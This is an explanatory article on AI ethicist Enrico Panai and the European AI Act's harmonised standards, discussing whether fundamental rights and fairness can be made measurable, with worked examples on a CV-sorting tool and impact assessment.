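# Enrico Panai on what technical standards can and cannot do for ethics and fundamental rights

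## Who is Enrico Panai, and what are AI standards being asked to do?

Enrico Panai is an AI ethicist who works in France and Italy. He convenes WG4, the European working group on the foundational and societal aspects of AI. WG4 is part of JTC 21, the joint committee in which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft technical standards for AI. Much of the group's work supports the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements, test methods or procedures. Companies can choose whether to follow it, but under the AI Act, following certain standards brings a legal advantage, so their wording can affect people who never read them.

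### From philosophy to standards committees

Panai earned a degree in philosophy and then a doctorate in AI ethics and cybergeography (roughly, the study of digital networks as a kind of space) at the University of Sassari in Sardinia, according to a biography from the energy company Enel. Panai also taught digital humanities there for six years. According to the speaker page of WAICF, an AI festival in Cannes, Panai moved to France in 2007 and has since worked as a consultant with large corporations. More recent posts include teaching at Emlyon Business School and the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan.

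Panai has been president of the Association of AI Ethicists since 2022, founded the consultancy BeEthical.be, and sits on the board of ForHumanity, an organisation that develops independent audits of AI. The University of Malta's *The Ethics and Politics of AI* (2025), the announcement of a talk Panai gave in May 2025, lists these roles. Part of Panai's income therefore comes from the market that the standards will shape.

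Panai also translated *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, into French. A summary of one of Panai's proposals, published by StandICT.eu, a programme that funds experts to take part in standards work, sets out a plan to use "distributed morality mechanisms" to reduce risk. Distributed morality is Floridi's term for good or bad outcomes that arise from many small actions, none of which matters much alone. Someone who thinks about ethics this way has an obvious reason to care about shared procedures, although the summary does not make this argument explicitly.

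Panai belongs to the AI ethics committee of AFNOR, France's national standards body, and takes part in the trustworthiness group of the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two global standards organisations. At European level, Panai led work on AI-enhanced nudging (designs that steer people's choices) and on the skills an AI ethicist should have, and now convenes WG4.

### What a convenor decides

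A convenor chairs a working group, which means calling meetings, setting the agenda, keeping the experts to the timetable, judging when they have reached consensus and reporting to the parent committee. The convenor influences the pace and tone of the work but cannot write a standard alone or approve one.

The chair of WG4 can settle little, as the handling of one of the group's drafts shows. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce with a JTC 21 task group, follows that draft through the winter of 2025–26. In December the draft's editor circulated a revised text with an answer to each comment. Experts who disliked an answer had until 4 January to ask for reconsideration, and the group reviewed those requests on 7 and 9 January. The text then went to the European Commission for a check,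 with a public enquiry still to come.

Bodies above the working group can also change how it works. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC were worried about delay, so they told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional.

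Panai claims somewhat more for the role, writing in a fellowship statement for StandICT.eu that the convenorship keeps WG4's trustworthiness framework aligned with the international work, so that European positions influence the global baseline. (The statement is undated, but it probably came after February 2026, because it describes a framework in five parts and there were still only two then.) Such influence through coordination is plausible, but it also means that a WG4 text records what a committee could agree on rather than Panai's personal opinion.

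### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

A hypothetical small company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs can illustrate the route from law to standard. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives this kind of software as an example of a high-risk AI system, meaning one used for a purpose that the law lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights.

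The company first faces the essential requirements, the broadly worded duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 10, for instance, requires the company to look for, prevent and correct biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But it sets no limit on imbalance and specifies no test, so even a careful engineer could read it and not know when the work was done.

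To fill such gaps, the European Commission asks the standards bodies for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that support an EU law. It requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and revised the request in June 2025 to fit the final law. It tied the revised request to Articles 9 to 15.

Experts who join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies then write the text by consensus. This doesn't require unanimity, only that no important interest keeps opposing a point of substance. The bias duty went to WG3, the engineering group, as prEN 18283 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" an adopted one). Experts spent three days in Delft in January 2026 working on this draft and a companion draft on datasets, and hoped to send both to the Commission by 15 June.

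After the experts, the countries vote on the draft. A different standard illustrates this stage better because it has gone further. Article 17 of the Act requires our CV-sorting company to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The matching draft standard, prEN 18286, failed its public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version, EN 18286, on 12 July.

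Adoption alone gives the company no legal benefit under the Act. The Commission must first assess the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It did so for EN 18286 through an implementing decision, and the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

Citation triggers the presumption of conformity, which means that a product that follows a cited standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that public authorities then carry the burden of disproving conformity. This matters more than usual for a hiring system, because no outside assessor has to approve the product before it goes on sale. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including hiring, and recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation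 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, indicates that only the biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessment bodies. Our company will therefore check its own work against the standard.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a company that follows EN 18286 has evidence of orderly procedures but no comparable evidence on whether its software ranks women fairly. For high-risk systems, the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) attaches the presumption to one section of the Act, which ends at Article 15. The duty to run a quality management system falls outside that section, in Article 17. The recitals of the 2026 amendment use the looser phrase "requirements or obligations". The legal protection given by the first AI standard is therefore less settled than its citation might suggest.

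Harmonised standards are voluntary, so our company may ignore them and prove compliance in some other way. Defenders of this system often point this out. The abstract for Panai's Malta talk, on 5 May 2025, describes the standards as an economical and secure route to compliance, but calls their voluntary character "a relatively weak argument" against critics. Panai gives no reason there, but one is the burden of proof. A small firm that departs from the standard has to build its own legal case, while a competitor that follows it is presumed to comply. The concession is notable because Panai runs a group that writes these standards, and it makes the content of the group's work more important.

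### Why fundamental rights change the task

The EU has used this method for decades, mostly for health and safety. Harmonised standards cover machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, as well as a few areas outside health and safety, such as website accessibility. The harm is usually physical, and engineers broadly agree on how to test for it. For example, laboratories in different countries should agree on whether a toy sheds parts small enough to choke a child.

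The AI Act keeps the method but widens the goal to protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the standards have to do the same. According to ETUC's newsletter, the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, covers both kinds of risk. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring among the key examples of high-risk AI and warns that biased decisions can ruin lives.

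Suppose the CV-sorting software puts fewer women than men on the shortlist. An engineer can measure the gap precisely, but whether it is unlawful depends on the job, the reasons for the selection criteria and whether a less harmful method was available. Courts usually settle such questions case by case, after the event, while a standard has to give the company something to do beforehand. Panai's abstract makes the related, more general point that AI brings areas of high uncertainty and that AI ethics is "a crucial tool" for reducing them. The abstract leaves open how much of that uncertainty a written specification can remove.

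### Where the standards and deadlines stand

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards, and official documents give different dates for the next one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the revised request moved the deadline to August 2025 and the standards bodies missed that too. A presentation in the files of the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Even if the later date is correct, EN 18286 was the only requested standard to meet it.

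The boards' exceptional measures of October 2025 were meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By late October only EN 18286 had become a harmonised standard under the Act, and the Parliament's researchers described the rest as still under development. EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, is also listed as published in a 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards and quality.

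| Document | Subject | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| EN 18274 | Competence of AI ethicists | Published, not cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229, several parts | Trustworthiness framework (WG4) | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft |

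The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The reasons given in its recitals include the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The recitals also mention common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, but those were late as well.

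Our CV-sorting company therefore has about a year. It may have much longer if it launches before the deadline, because under recital 39 a type and model of system already lawfully on the market by that point can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches later, or significantly redesigns its product, must comply in full and would like a bias standard to follow by the deadline. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the close of its enquiry to its citation, including the repair work after a failed vote. At that speed, the bias standard, prEN 18283, would have to close its enquiry by mid-March 2027 to be cited in time. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and a smoother vote could save time.

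The procedure may change in the meantime. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole standardisation system to make it faster and give smaller companies more of a voice, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). On 27 November Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

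## Can ethics and fundamental rights be turned into measurable specifications?

Official accounts of harmonised standards assume that ethics and fundamental rights can be turned into measurable specifications. AgID (2026), Italy's agency for digital government, says these standards translate the law's essential requirements into verifiable technical specifications. Panai's answer is more qualified.

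### Ethics in the adjectives

Panai addresses this question most fully in Byford and Panai's *97. Running faster with Enrico Panai* (2025), a podcast interview hosted by Ben Byford and recorded that January. Panai said that many companies treat ethics and compliance as the same thing, although a company can obey every law and standard and still act unacceptably. Panai argued that ethics enters the law through its adjectives and adverbs, and gave "acceptable", "sufficient" and "preferable" as examples from the AI Act. In Panai's view, a company needs a board of competent people to decide where acceptability begins. Panai said "you will never have a universal number for that" and warned that anyone who tries to set one risks making a big mistake.

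This rules out only a universal threshold. It would still allow a hospital or a bank to set its own, provided that competent people chose it.

Panai thinks an ethicist should make sure the company decides with the right information and a good rationale, but should not make the choice for it. An ethicist who passes moral judgement will defend it and stop listening to others, which Panai regards as a conflict of interest. Panai quoted a doctoral student who adapted a line from Kant to say that ethicists without procedures are blind, and procedures without ethicists are "mere intellectual play". A standard can supply the procedures, but in Panai's view a firm is only washing its image if it adopts them without anyone who understands what transparency means in its case.

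This answer replaces the difficulty of setting a number with that of relying on a board. Someone still has to decide who is competent, whom the board answers to, and what happens when two boards reach opposite conclusions about the same system. EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, addresses only the first question.

### Information ethics and enforceable accountability

Panai gives the philosophical background in an undated abstract for Shiv Nadar University's *Seminar on Why Ethics is relevant for AI algorithm compliance*. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can act and changes the "infosphere", and that information ethics has the right tools for the resulting risks.

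Information ethics, Luciano Floridi's theory of what deserves moral concern, extends that concern beyond people and animals to anything that can be described as a body of information. Together, these things make up an environment called the infosphere, and an action is bad to the extent that it destroys, corrupts or impoverishes that environment. Floridi calls this damage entropy, a word borrowed loosely from physics. On this theory, CV-sorting software that builds a false profile of an applicant does harm even if the applicant never finds out.

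No instrument measures entropy in this sense. In the podcast, Panai called the principle "very metaphysical" and listed transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy as the "proxy characteristics" that everyone cites when they say a system should be ethical. A proxy is a stand-in that people can check more easily than the thing they care about.

The same four proxies are the subjects of four of the five parts of prEN 18229, WG4's trustworthiness framework. Panai's fellowship statement for StandICT.eu is much more confident about them, promising that the framework will make accountability "enforceable rather than aspirational" and give regulators, assessors and civil society organisations a "verifiable benchmark".

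The two positions are compatible if enforcement applies to the evidence a company must provide. An authority can require a company to keep logs and explain its system, and can penalise it for failing to. Someone must still judge whether the company treated people acceptably, as Panai said in the podcast. The positions conflict if meeting the benchmark counts as proof that the result was acceptable, as the presumption of conformity encourages people to assume. The fellowship statement is probably later, so Panai may have become more optimistic. But Panai wrote it in support of funded work, which is a reason to stress benefits, so the podcast is probably the better guide to Panai's view of measurement.

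### What a tester could check in prEN 18229

The fellowship statement describes five parts that the Commission could cite independently: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Panai expects this to save small firms money, because a firm with a narrow product could show conformity with only the one or two parts relevant to it. The saving looks doubtful for high-risk AI systems, because these parts support the duties in Articles 12 to 15 of the Act, which apply to every such system.

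Alessio Tartaro's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* (Sassari, 2025/26), sets out what those articles demand. Panai co-supervised the thesis, but its conclusions are Tartaro's. The tests below are illustrations that use the CV-sorting company.

Logging is the easiest part to test. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record relevant events automatically, so a tester can submit 500 job applications and check for 500 complete entries. The Act leaves the format and storage period largely open, and a standards committee can specify both. Deciding which events are relevant is harder. Logging every time a recruiter opens a rejected CV would show whether anyone reviews the software's decisions, but it would also put the recruiter under surveillance.

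Transparency, in Article 13, mainly concerns the instructions the supplier gives the employer. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable misuse and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups. An inspector can check that each item is included, and can even quiz recruiters who have read the instructions. Whether the information is clear and complete enough depends on who is reading it and what they have to decide.

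A tester can check some parts of human oversight directly, by pressing the stop button or reversing a candidate's rejection and seeing what happens. Article 14 also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A tester could measure this by placing 20 good candidates among the rejections and counting how many the recruiters reinstate, but no test shows how many they must reinstate for oversight to be adequate. The Act requires oversight to be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. Tartaro suggests that, for the same system, a technology firm might accept audits after the event while a human rights organisation might insist on continuous human involvement.

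Measuring a system's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its outputs against. For a tool that reads X-rays, later biopsies may provide them. For a hiring tool, the answers treated as correct usually come from earlier managers' decisions about whom to hire or promote, and those managers may have been biased. Even if the answers were perfect, someone would still have to decide whether it is worse to reject a good candidate or to shortlist a poor one.

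**Robustness** means that a system keeps working when conditions change. A tester can alter a CV's layout, leave out a date or misspell a job title, and see whether the ranking changes. The committee must still choose which disturbances to include and how much change to tolerate. This is harder for AI than for most products. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the obstacles. A pass in the laboratory may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will rank next year's applicants.

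### One hiring tool, two measures of fairness

Better measurement does not remove the need for judgement, as a simple numerical example (not from Panai) shows. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 100 applicants and selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
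| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 6 |
| Total selected | 52 | 38 |

Whether the tool treats the two groups equally depends on the measure. Its error rates are the same, since it rejects 20% of qualified people and accepts 10% of unqualified people in both groups. But group B's selection rate is only 0.73 of group A's (38 divided by 52).

The difference comes from the groups' different shares of qualified applicants, not from a hidden fault in the tool. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, the tool selects 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of that group, or 0.1 + 0.7*p*, so the two groups' selection rates can match only if *p* is the same in both. To select 52 people from group B, the tool would have to take at least 12 unqualified applicants, even if it selected all 40 qualified ones. That is 20% of the group's unqualified applicants, twice the rate in group A, so the error rates would no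 longer match.

A standard can define both measures exactly and require companies to report them. The choice between them depends largely on why the groups differ, which the software's output cannot show. Equal error rates look fair if the 60 and the 40 reflect skills the job really needs, but they pass an old unfairness on to new applicants if those numbers reflect which people earlier employers chose to train.

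Such conflicts also occur in real systems. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) cites COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending in the United States. COMPAS penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but satisfied another. The paper also describes fairness measures for facial recognition from NIST, the US standards institute. Some compare the groups with the best and worst results, and a slight change in the test can reverse the result. Others average the errors of all groups, which is more stable but can hide very poor performance for one group.

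Setting a threshold requires a further choice. In 1978, US enforcement agencies adopted one for hiring. They would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool above, with a ratio of 0.73, would fall below this threshold, but would meet it if it selected four more people from group B. So a number can be useful in discrimination cases, at least as a signal to start asking about an employer's reasons. But there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75, and the threshold was a choice made by public authorities who could answer for it.

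### Vague words and missing science

Tartaro generalises the problem in the thesis's fifth chapter, which addresses whether standards can do the job the law gives them, but not whether standard-setters have the right to do it. The argument depends on three words in the Act, which requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", accuracy "appropriate" and oversight "commensurate".

Tartaro, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, calls these words both vague and contestable. A vague word has borderline cases, such as whether 27°C counts as "hot". A contestable word, such as "fair", also contains a value judgement, so people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it applies. A committee could remove vagueness by agreeing on a cut-off, but for a contestable word the cut-off itself is in dispute.

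Standards often set numerical limits. The European standard for finger paints, for example, limits climbazole, a preservative, to 0.2%. Tartaro argues that it would be harder to justify requiring a melanoma detector to miss fewer than 13.6% of cases, a figure he takes from research on diagnostic errors. Toxicologists have shared methods for working out a safe dose of climbazole, and an official scientific committee to apply them, while AI has no comparable basis for the 13.6% limit. The figure would also depend on unstated value judgments, such as the view that a machine is good enough once it matches human doctors. A committee of people with different interests is unlikely to agree on those judgments.

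Tartaro also addresses a harder comparison, with medical devices. EU law already requires their makers to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and this has proved workable. Tartaro attributes this to established rules for clinical investigations and wide agreement about which trade-offs are tolerable. The provider of a hypothetical chatbot for doctors, "DoctorLLM", has neither. It would even have to decide how much evidence of accuracy was enough, which depends partly on how harmful an error would be.

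This reply weakens the strongest version of the argument. Tartaro makes two different claims about specifying these words technically, sometimes calling it "arguably impossible" and sometimes writing that standards cannot *yet* do it. The climbazole limit contains a value judgement too, because toxicology can estimate the harm at each dose but cannot determine how large a safety margin children deserve. People accept the limit because they broadly agree about the margin. If agreement is what matters, AI standards could improve as evidence accumulates, and sooner for medical tools than for hiring, where people disagree more about values. Tartaro allows for something like this, suggesting that existing methods in healthcare and the car industry might be adapted.

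An agreed test can still measure the wrong thing. Tartaro cites a case before the EU's Court of Justice about the international standards for measuring cigarette emissions. The standard smoking machine leaves tiny holes in the filter open, but smokers cover them with their fingers and lips. Health campaigners presented evidence that real emissions were up to 20 times higher than the machine recorded. In 2022 the court ruled on the legal status of the standards without examining the method. A fairness test with a similar flaw could go unchallenged for years.

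If standards leave these words open, Tartaro expects whoever assesses conformity to interpret them. For our CV-sorting company, that is the company itself. A cautious firm and a permissive one could reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, and both could formally comply.

### When a right needs a judge

Gornet and Maxwell, both at Télécom Paris, argue that whether a right has been violated depends too much on the circumstances for a technical standard to certify that no violation has occurred, so a judge has to decide. Ho-Dac (2023) had already noted that the draft Act and the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining the relationship.

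Gornet and Maxwell object mainly to thresholds. They argue that a fairness threshold amounts to a permitted level of discrimination, which is legally unacceptable, and that companies could use it to declare themselves "fair enough" and stop improving. In their view, a standard should therefore not specify which definition of fairness applies to a use, how much unfairness is tolerable or how to trade fairness against performance. They doubt that harmonised standards can leave these questions open, because the legal effects of such standards create pressure to set thresholds.

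The argument is convincing when applied to legal verdicts, because the table leaves out the facts a court would weigh in the hiring example. It is less convincing as an objection to all thresholds. The American four-fifths figure does not permit a fixed amount of discrimination, since an employer can lose a case while above it or win while below it. The CV-sorting company also still has to decide before launch whether 0.73 is a reason to stop.

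The Act also does not make standards a substitute for judges. A rejected applicant can still sue under equality law, whatever standard the software's supplier followed. Gornet and Maxwell's worry about appearances remains, however. Products that meet the Act's requirements carry the CE mark, which consumers often mistake for a guarantee of quality, and people may likewise take it as proof that a system respects their rights. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has also advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights, but it has stayed involved. ANEC (2024) announced an online session that October at which Panai and one of its experts in WG4 would discuss the trustworthiness standard and how to influence it.

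### Standards for procedures and for particular uses

The usual reply to both arguments is that standards should specify procedures and leave the verdicts to others. Gornet and Maxwell accept much of this. They would let standards describe how to manage risk, who in a company should be responsible and what skills those people need. Standards could also provide a common vocabulary and a full set of fairness measures. Published scores would let buyers compare products, and suppliers might compete to improve their scores.

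Tartaro proposes a more demanding version, an "AI Act Compliance Case" modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. The supplier would have to write down each difficult choice, the options and values it considered, the evidence and its weaknesses, and the reasons for the final trade-off. Standards would set the structure and the accepted testing methods. For the hiring tool, the company would have to report both the equal error rates and the 0.73 in the file, and explain why it gave one priority. A regulator could see at once if the company had left out the second figure.

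This comes close to the process Panai described in the podcast, in which competent people choose a threshold and explain why. It is also the most plausible way to give "enforceable" accountability some meaning. But Tartaro concedes that authorities would need much more time to judge an argument than to check a measurement, and that they might disagree about what makes an argument good. The thesis also shows the risk of relying on paperwork with the case of the French company PIP, whose breast implants a certification body approved on the basis of documents while PIP was using unauthorised silicone that harmed thousands of women. A compliance case is also a document, and an inspector without access to the system and the power to test it may be unable to tell whether the supplier's claims are true.

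Gornet has since proposed standards for specific uses of AI, which would narrow the problem. A standard for all high-risk AI systems has to cover exam marking and border control as well as hiring, so it can hardly set one measure of fairness that suits them all. A standard for CV-sorting could specify which groups to compare, how many applicants a reliable test needs and what counts as evidence that someone is qualified. It could draw on decades of employment cases, much as Tartaro suggests medical AI could draw on existing medical practice.

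Writing standards for specific uses would add work to a system that has struggled to finish the general ones. Even with a hiring standard, someone would have to choose the selection ratio that triggers a review. Gornet and Maxwell would leave regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable. It would be workable for the standards committee to define the ratio and how to calculate it, and for a public authority to set and defend the threshold for review.

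## What is impact assessment meant to add?

An impact assessment is a study of how using a system will affect people, ideally done before the system is used. Tests of the CV-sorting software show how it ranks CVs, but an impact assessment also covers what happens to applicants once a particular employer relies on that ranking. A fundamental rights impact assessment covers harm to legally protected rights, while a societal impact assessment also covers wider effects on groups, institutions and society.

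### Effects that a product test misses

Some of a system's effects depend on where people use it. Suppose a public hospital and a private warehouse chain buy the same CV-sorting software. At the hospital, a recruiter reads every rejected CV. The warehouse chain sends its rejections automatically and has nobody to hear complaints. The software makes the same errors in both places, but the hospital is much more likely to correct them.

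Other effects don't show up in an average because the group they fall on is too small. Software that marks down gaps in employment could reject most people who took years off to care for a relative, with little change in its overall accuracy. A tester can measure this, but only after someone has thought to check carers as a group.

Harm can also build up across many users of a system. The hiring tool in the earlier example rejected 20% of qualified applicants. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers whose methods each have that error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of five wrongful rejections is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same tool and it scores the CV the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. No single employer's test results would reveal the difference. The problem could grow if the supplier retrains the tool on the people its customers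 hired, because that data would leave out the applicants it wrongly rejected.

The draft product standard on risk management, prEN 18228, does cover possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", according to ETUC. But a supplier often cannot know how each future customer will use its software, and an employer cannot see which tools the other four employers have bought. Someone would have to compare many assessments to notice the combined effect.

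### A tool for scoring ethical risks

Panai's main published work on assessment is a tool he developed with Tartaro and M. Z. Cocchiaro, which they described in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024. They developed it because standards bodies were writing general procedures for managing AI risk that organisations could struggle to put into practice. The tool addresses two features of AI risk that make this hard. The risk has several ethical dimensions, so a system may do well on one and badly on another, and the risk also changes with the setting.

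The tool has the three usual stages of risk assessment. The team first identifies what could go wrong in a particular use, such as the CV-sorting software marking down career gaps. It then analyses each risk, normally by estimating how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Finally, it evaluates the risks by comparing them with what the organisation is prepared to accept. The tool presents the results numerically and visually to help the organisation decide which risks to reduce.

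Numbers of this kind record a structured judgement and are not measurements. For example, a common scoring scheme multiplies likelihood by severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows what happens if the team ranks the harms by severity in the same order but doubles the severity score at each step, so that the scale runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity, even steps | Score | Severity, doubling steps | Score |
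|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps marked down | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Blind applicants shut out | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |

Career gaps rank first on the even scale, but blind applicants rank first on the doubling scale. No experiment can show which scale is correct, because the choice depends on how much worse the team thinks one harm is than another. This fits Panai's view in the 2025 podcast that no universal number marks where acceptability begins. The scores are still useful because a manager who disagrees can point to the 3 and argue that it should be a 5.

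The 2024 article is conceptual and contains no new data, so it offers no evidence on whether two teams using the tool on the same system would reach similar scores. Checking this would be an obvious first test.

### The WG4 project on fundamental rights

WG4 has its own project, JT021026, titled "Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights". ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported the decision to start it in March 2024.

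Panai has said very little in public about the impact assessment project. In a funding statement on StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* page, he writes one sentence about it, saying that the project identifies and reduces risks to fundamental rights, "ensuring AI systems align with EU values". That sentence gives the project's purpose but no method, and it covers rights but not the broader effects that a societal impact assessment would cover. The statement is undated. It describes the trustworthiness framework as having two parts, so Panai probably wrote it between mid-2025, when WG4 was still deciding whether to split the framework, and mid-2026, when there were more than two.

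JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential, so outsiders can judge the project's scope only from its title and brief descriptions like Panai's. The project was at the pre-draft stage in October 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*, and ETUC still listed it as work in progress in December 2025. Portail Qualité's July list, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows it as a draft technical report without a publication number.

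WG4's project on measuring AI's environmental impact has overtaken its project on rights. According to ETUC, in June 2025 the rights project already had formal approval, while the environmental one was only a preliminary item. By July 2026 the environmental document had become a numbered draft standard, prEN 18287. Energy use is measured in agreed units, which may have helped, though the AI Act also specifically asks for standardisation work on it.

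The rights project is very unlikely to give anyone a presumption of conformity, because a technical report provides information and does not set requirements. A harmonised standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to the law. In a later statement, Panai links the presumption to the prEN 18229 series and not to this project. Even a full standard might not provide the presumption, because the duty to assess effects on rights is in Article 27. Like the quality management duty, it falls outside the section that the presumption covers. "Ensuring" is therefore too strong a word for what the document could do, although good guidance could improve the assessments that the law requires.

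### Who must make an assessment

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, not to the providers that develop it or sell it under their own name. It covers only some deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The public hospital would therefore have to assess the CV-sorting software before using it, but the warehouse chain, whose applicants have less protection against errors, would not.

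The hospital would have to describe how it will use the software, how often and for how long, and which groups the software could affect. It would also have to set out the specific risks to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority. The article provides no scale for judging severity and no level of risk at which the hospital must abandon the plan.

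Rautio (2026), the director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, said in her speech *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026* that both providers and certain deployers will have to assess effects on rights. This is broadly right, because Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights. But the CV-sorting company would assess those effects as part of managing its product's risks, usually without knowing about the hospital's recruiters or complaints desk.

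ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI system impact assessment, was published in May 2025. It has the widest scope of the three documents, covering effects on individuals, groups and society. Organisations that develop or deploy AI can use it.

| | Article 27 | JT021026 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rights of people affected by one deployer's use | Fundamental rights | Individuals, groups and society |
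| Force | Legal duty for certain deployers | Guidance | Voluntary guidance |
| Position in late 2026 | Applies from December 2027 to the listed uses | Draft at last listing, in July | Published |

The hospital could use ISO/IEC 42005 to organise the work, and it could use WG4's report, once that exists, to think through the rights at stake. Neither document would replace the assessment that Article 27 requires.

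### Does a standard assessment become a form to fill in?

The main objection to standardised assessment is that it turns a difficult question into paperwork. In the chapter *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025), a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, links this to a change in EU policy. Expert groups advising EU institutions had taken a broad view of AI's effects on society, but the legislation followed the model of industrial safety, in which the test is whether a provider has reduced risk to an acceptable level. Mantelero attributes the change largely to industrial policy, since the EU had few strong AI companies and did not want to hold the sector back.

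Mantelero thinks an earlier question is whether the community where a system will operate finds it acceptable. The warehouse chain's applicants might object to automatic rejection even if the software were accurate, secure and lawful. Mantelero cites studies of Sidewalk Toronto, a high-tech district planned by a sister company of Google, as evidence that projects tend to fail when developers ignore this question. The example is weaker than it looks, because the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic when it withdrew in 2020.

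Better evidence comes from ALTAI, a long self-assessment questionnaire for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group published in 2020. Mantelero finds only four questions in it on society at large. One is whether the system could harm society or democracy, and a company could answer "no" without investigating anything.

Article 27 also relies on a questionnaire and requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template for it. Rautio's agency was helping to develop the template in April 2026. Rautio warned that companies and administrations rarely have the expertise to assess fundamental rights, even when they are willing. People without that expertise are likely to treat answering the template's questions as the whole assessment. In the podcast, Panai made a similar point about firms that adopt procedures but have no one who understands them.

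Mantelero would rely more on independent experts and on the people affected. But he concedes that societal impact has no benchmark as clear or as widely accepted as human rights law, and that the result depends partly on which experts are chosen and how they work. Two panels could therefore disagree about the warehouse chain, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had done the better job.

Common criteria could help with this. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) reviewed work on privacy, health, environmental and human rights assessments and drew up 25 questions for judging the quality of an AI impact assessment, rather than of the AI system itself. The questions cover the assessment's legal and ethical basis, process, methods, engagement with outsiders and oversight. One intended use is to expose "ethics-washing",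 though the researchers had not yet tried the questions on real cases. The benchmark is international human rights law, which makes assessments easier to compare but leaves much of Mantelero's question about acceptability unanswered.

Several of the 25 questions are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, such as whether the assessment can stop a project, whether it changed the design, and whether anyone independent carried it out. Article 27 does poorly on these because it does not require independent assessors or expressly bar deployment after a bad result. The Act also only encourages deployers to consult affected people. According to ETUC, a guide published in December 2025 by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights goes further, treating the assessment as a decision point before deployment and including affected people and public transparency.

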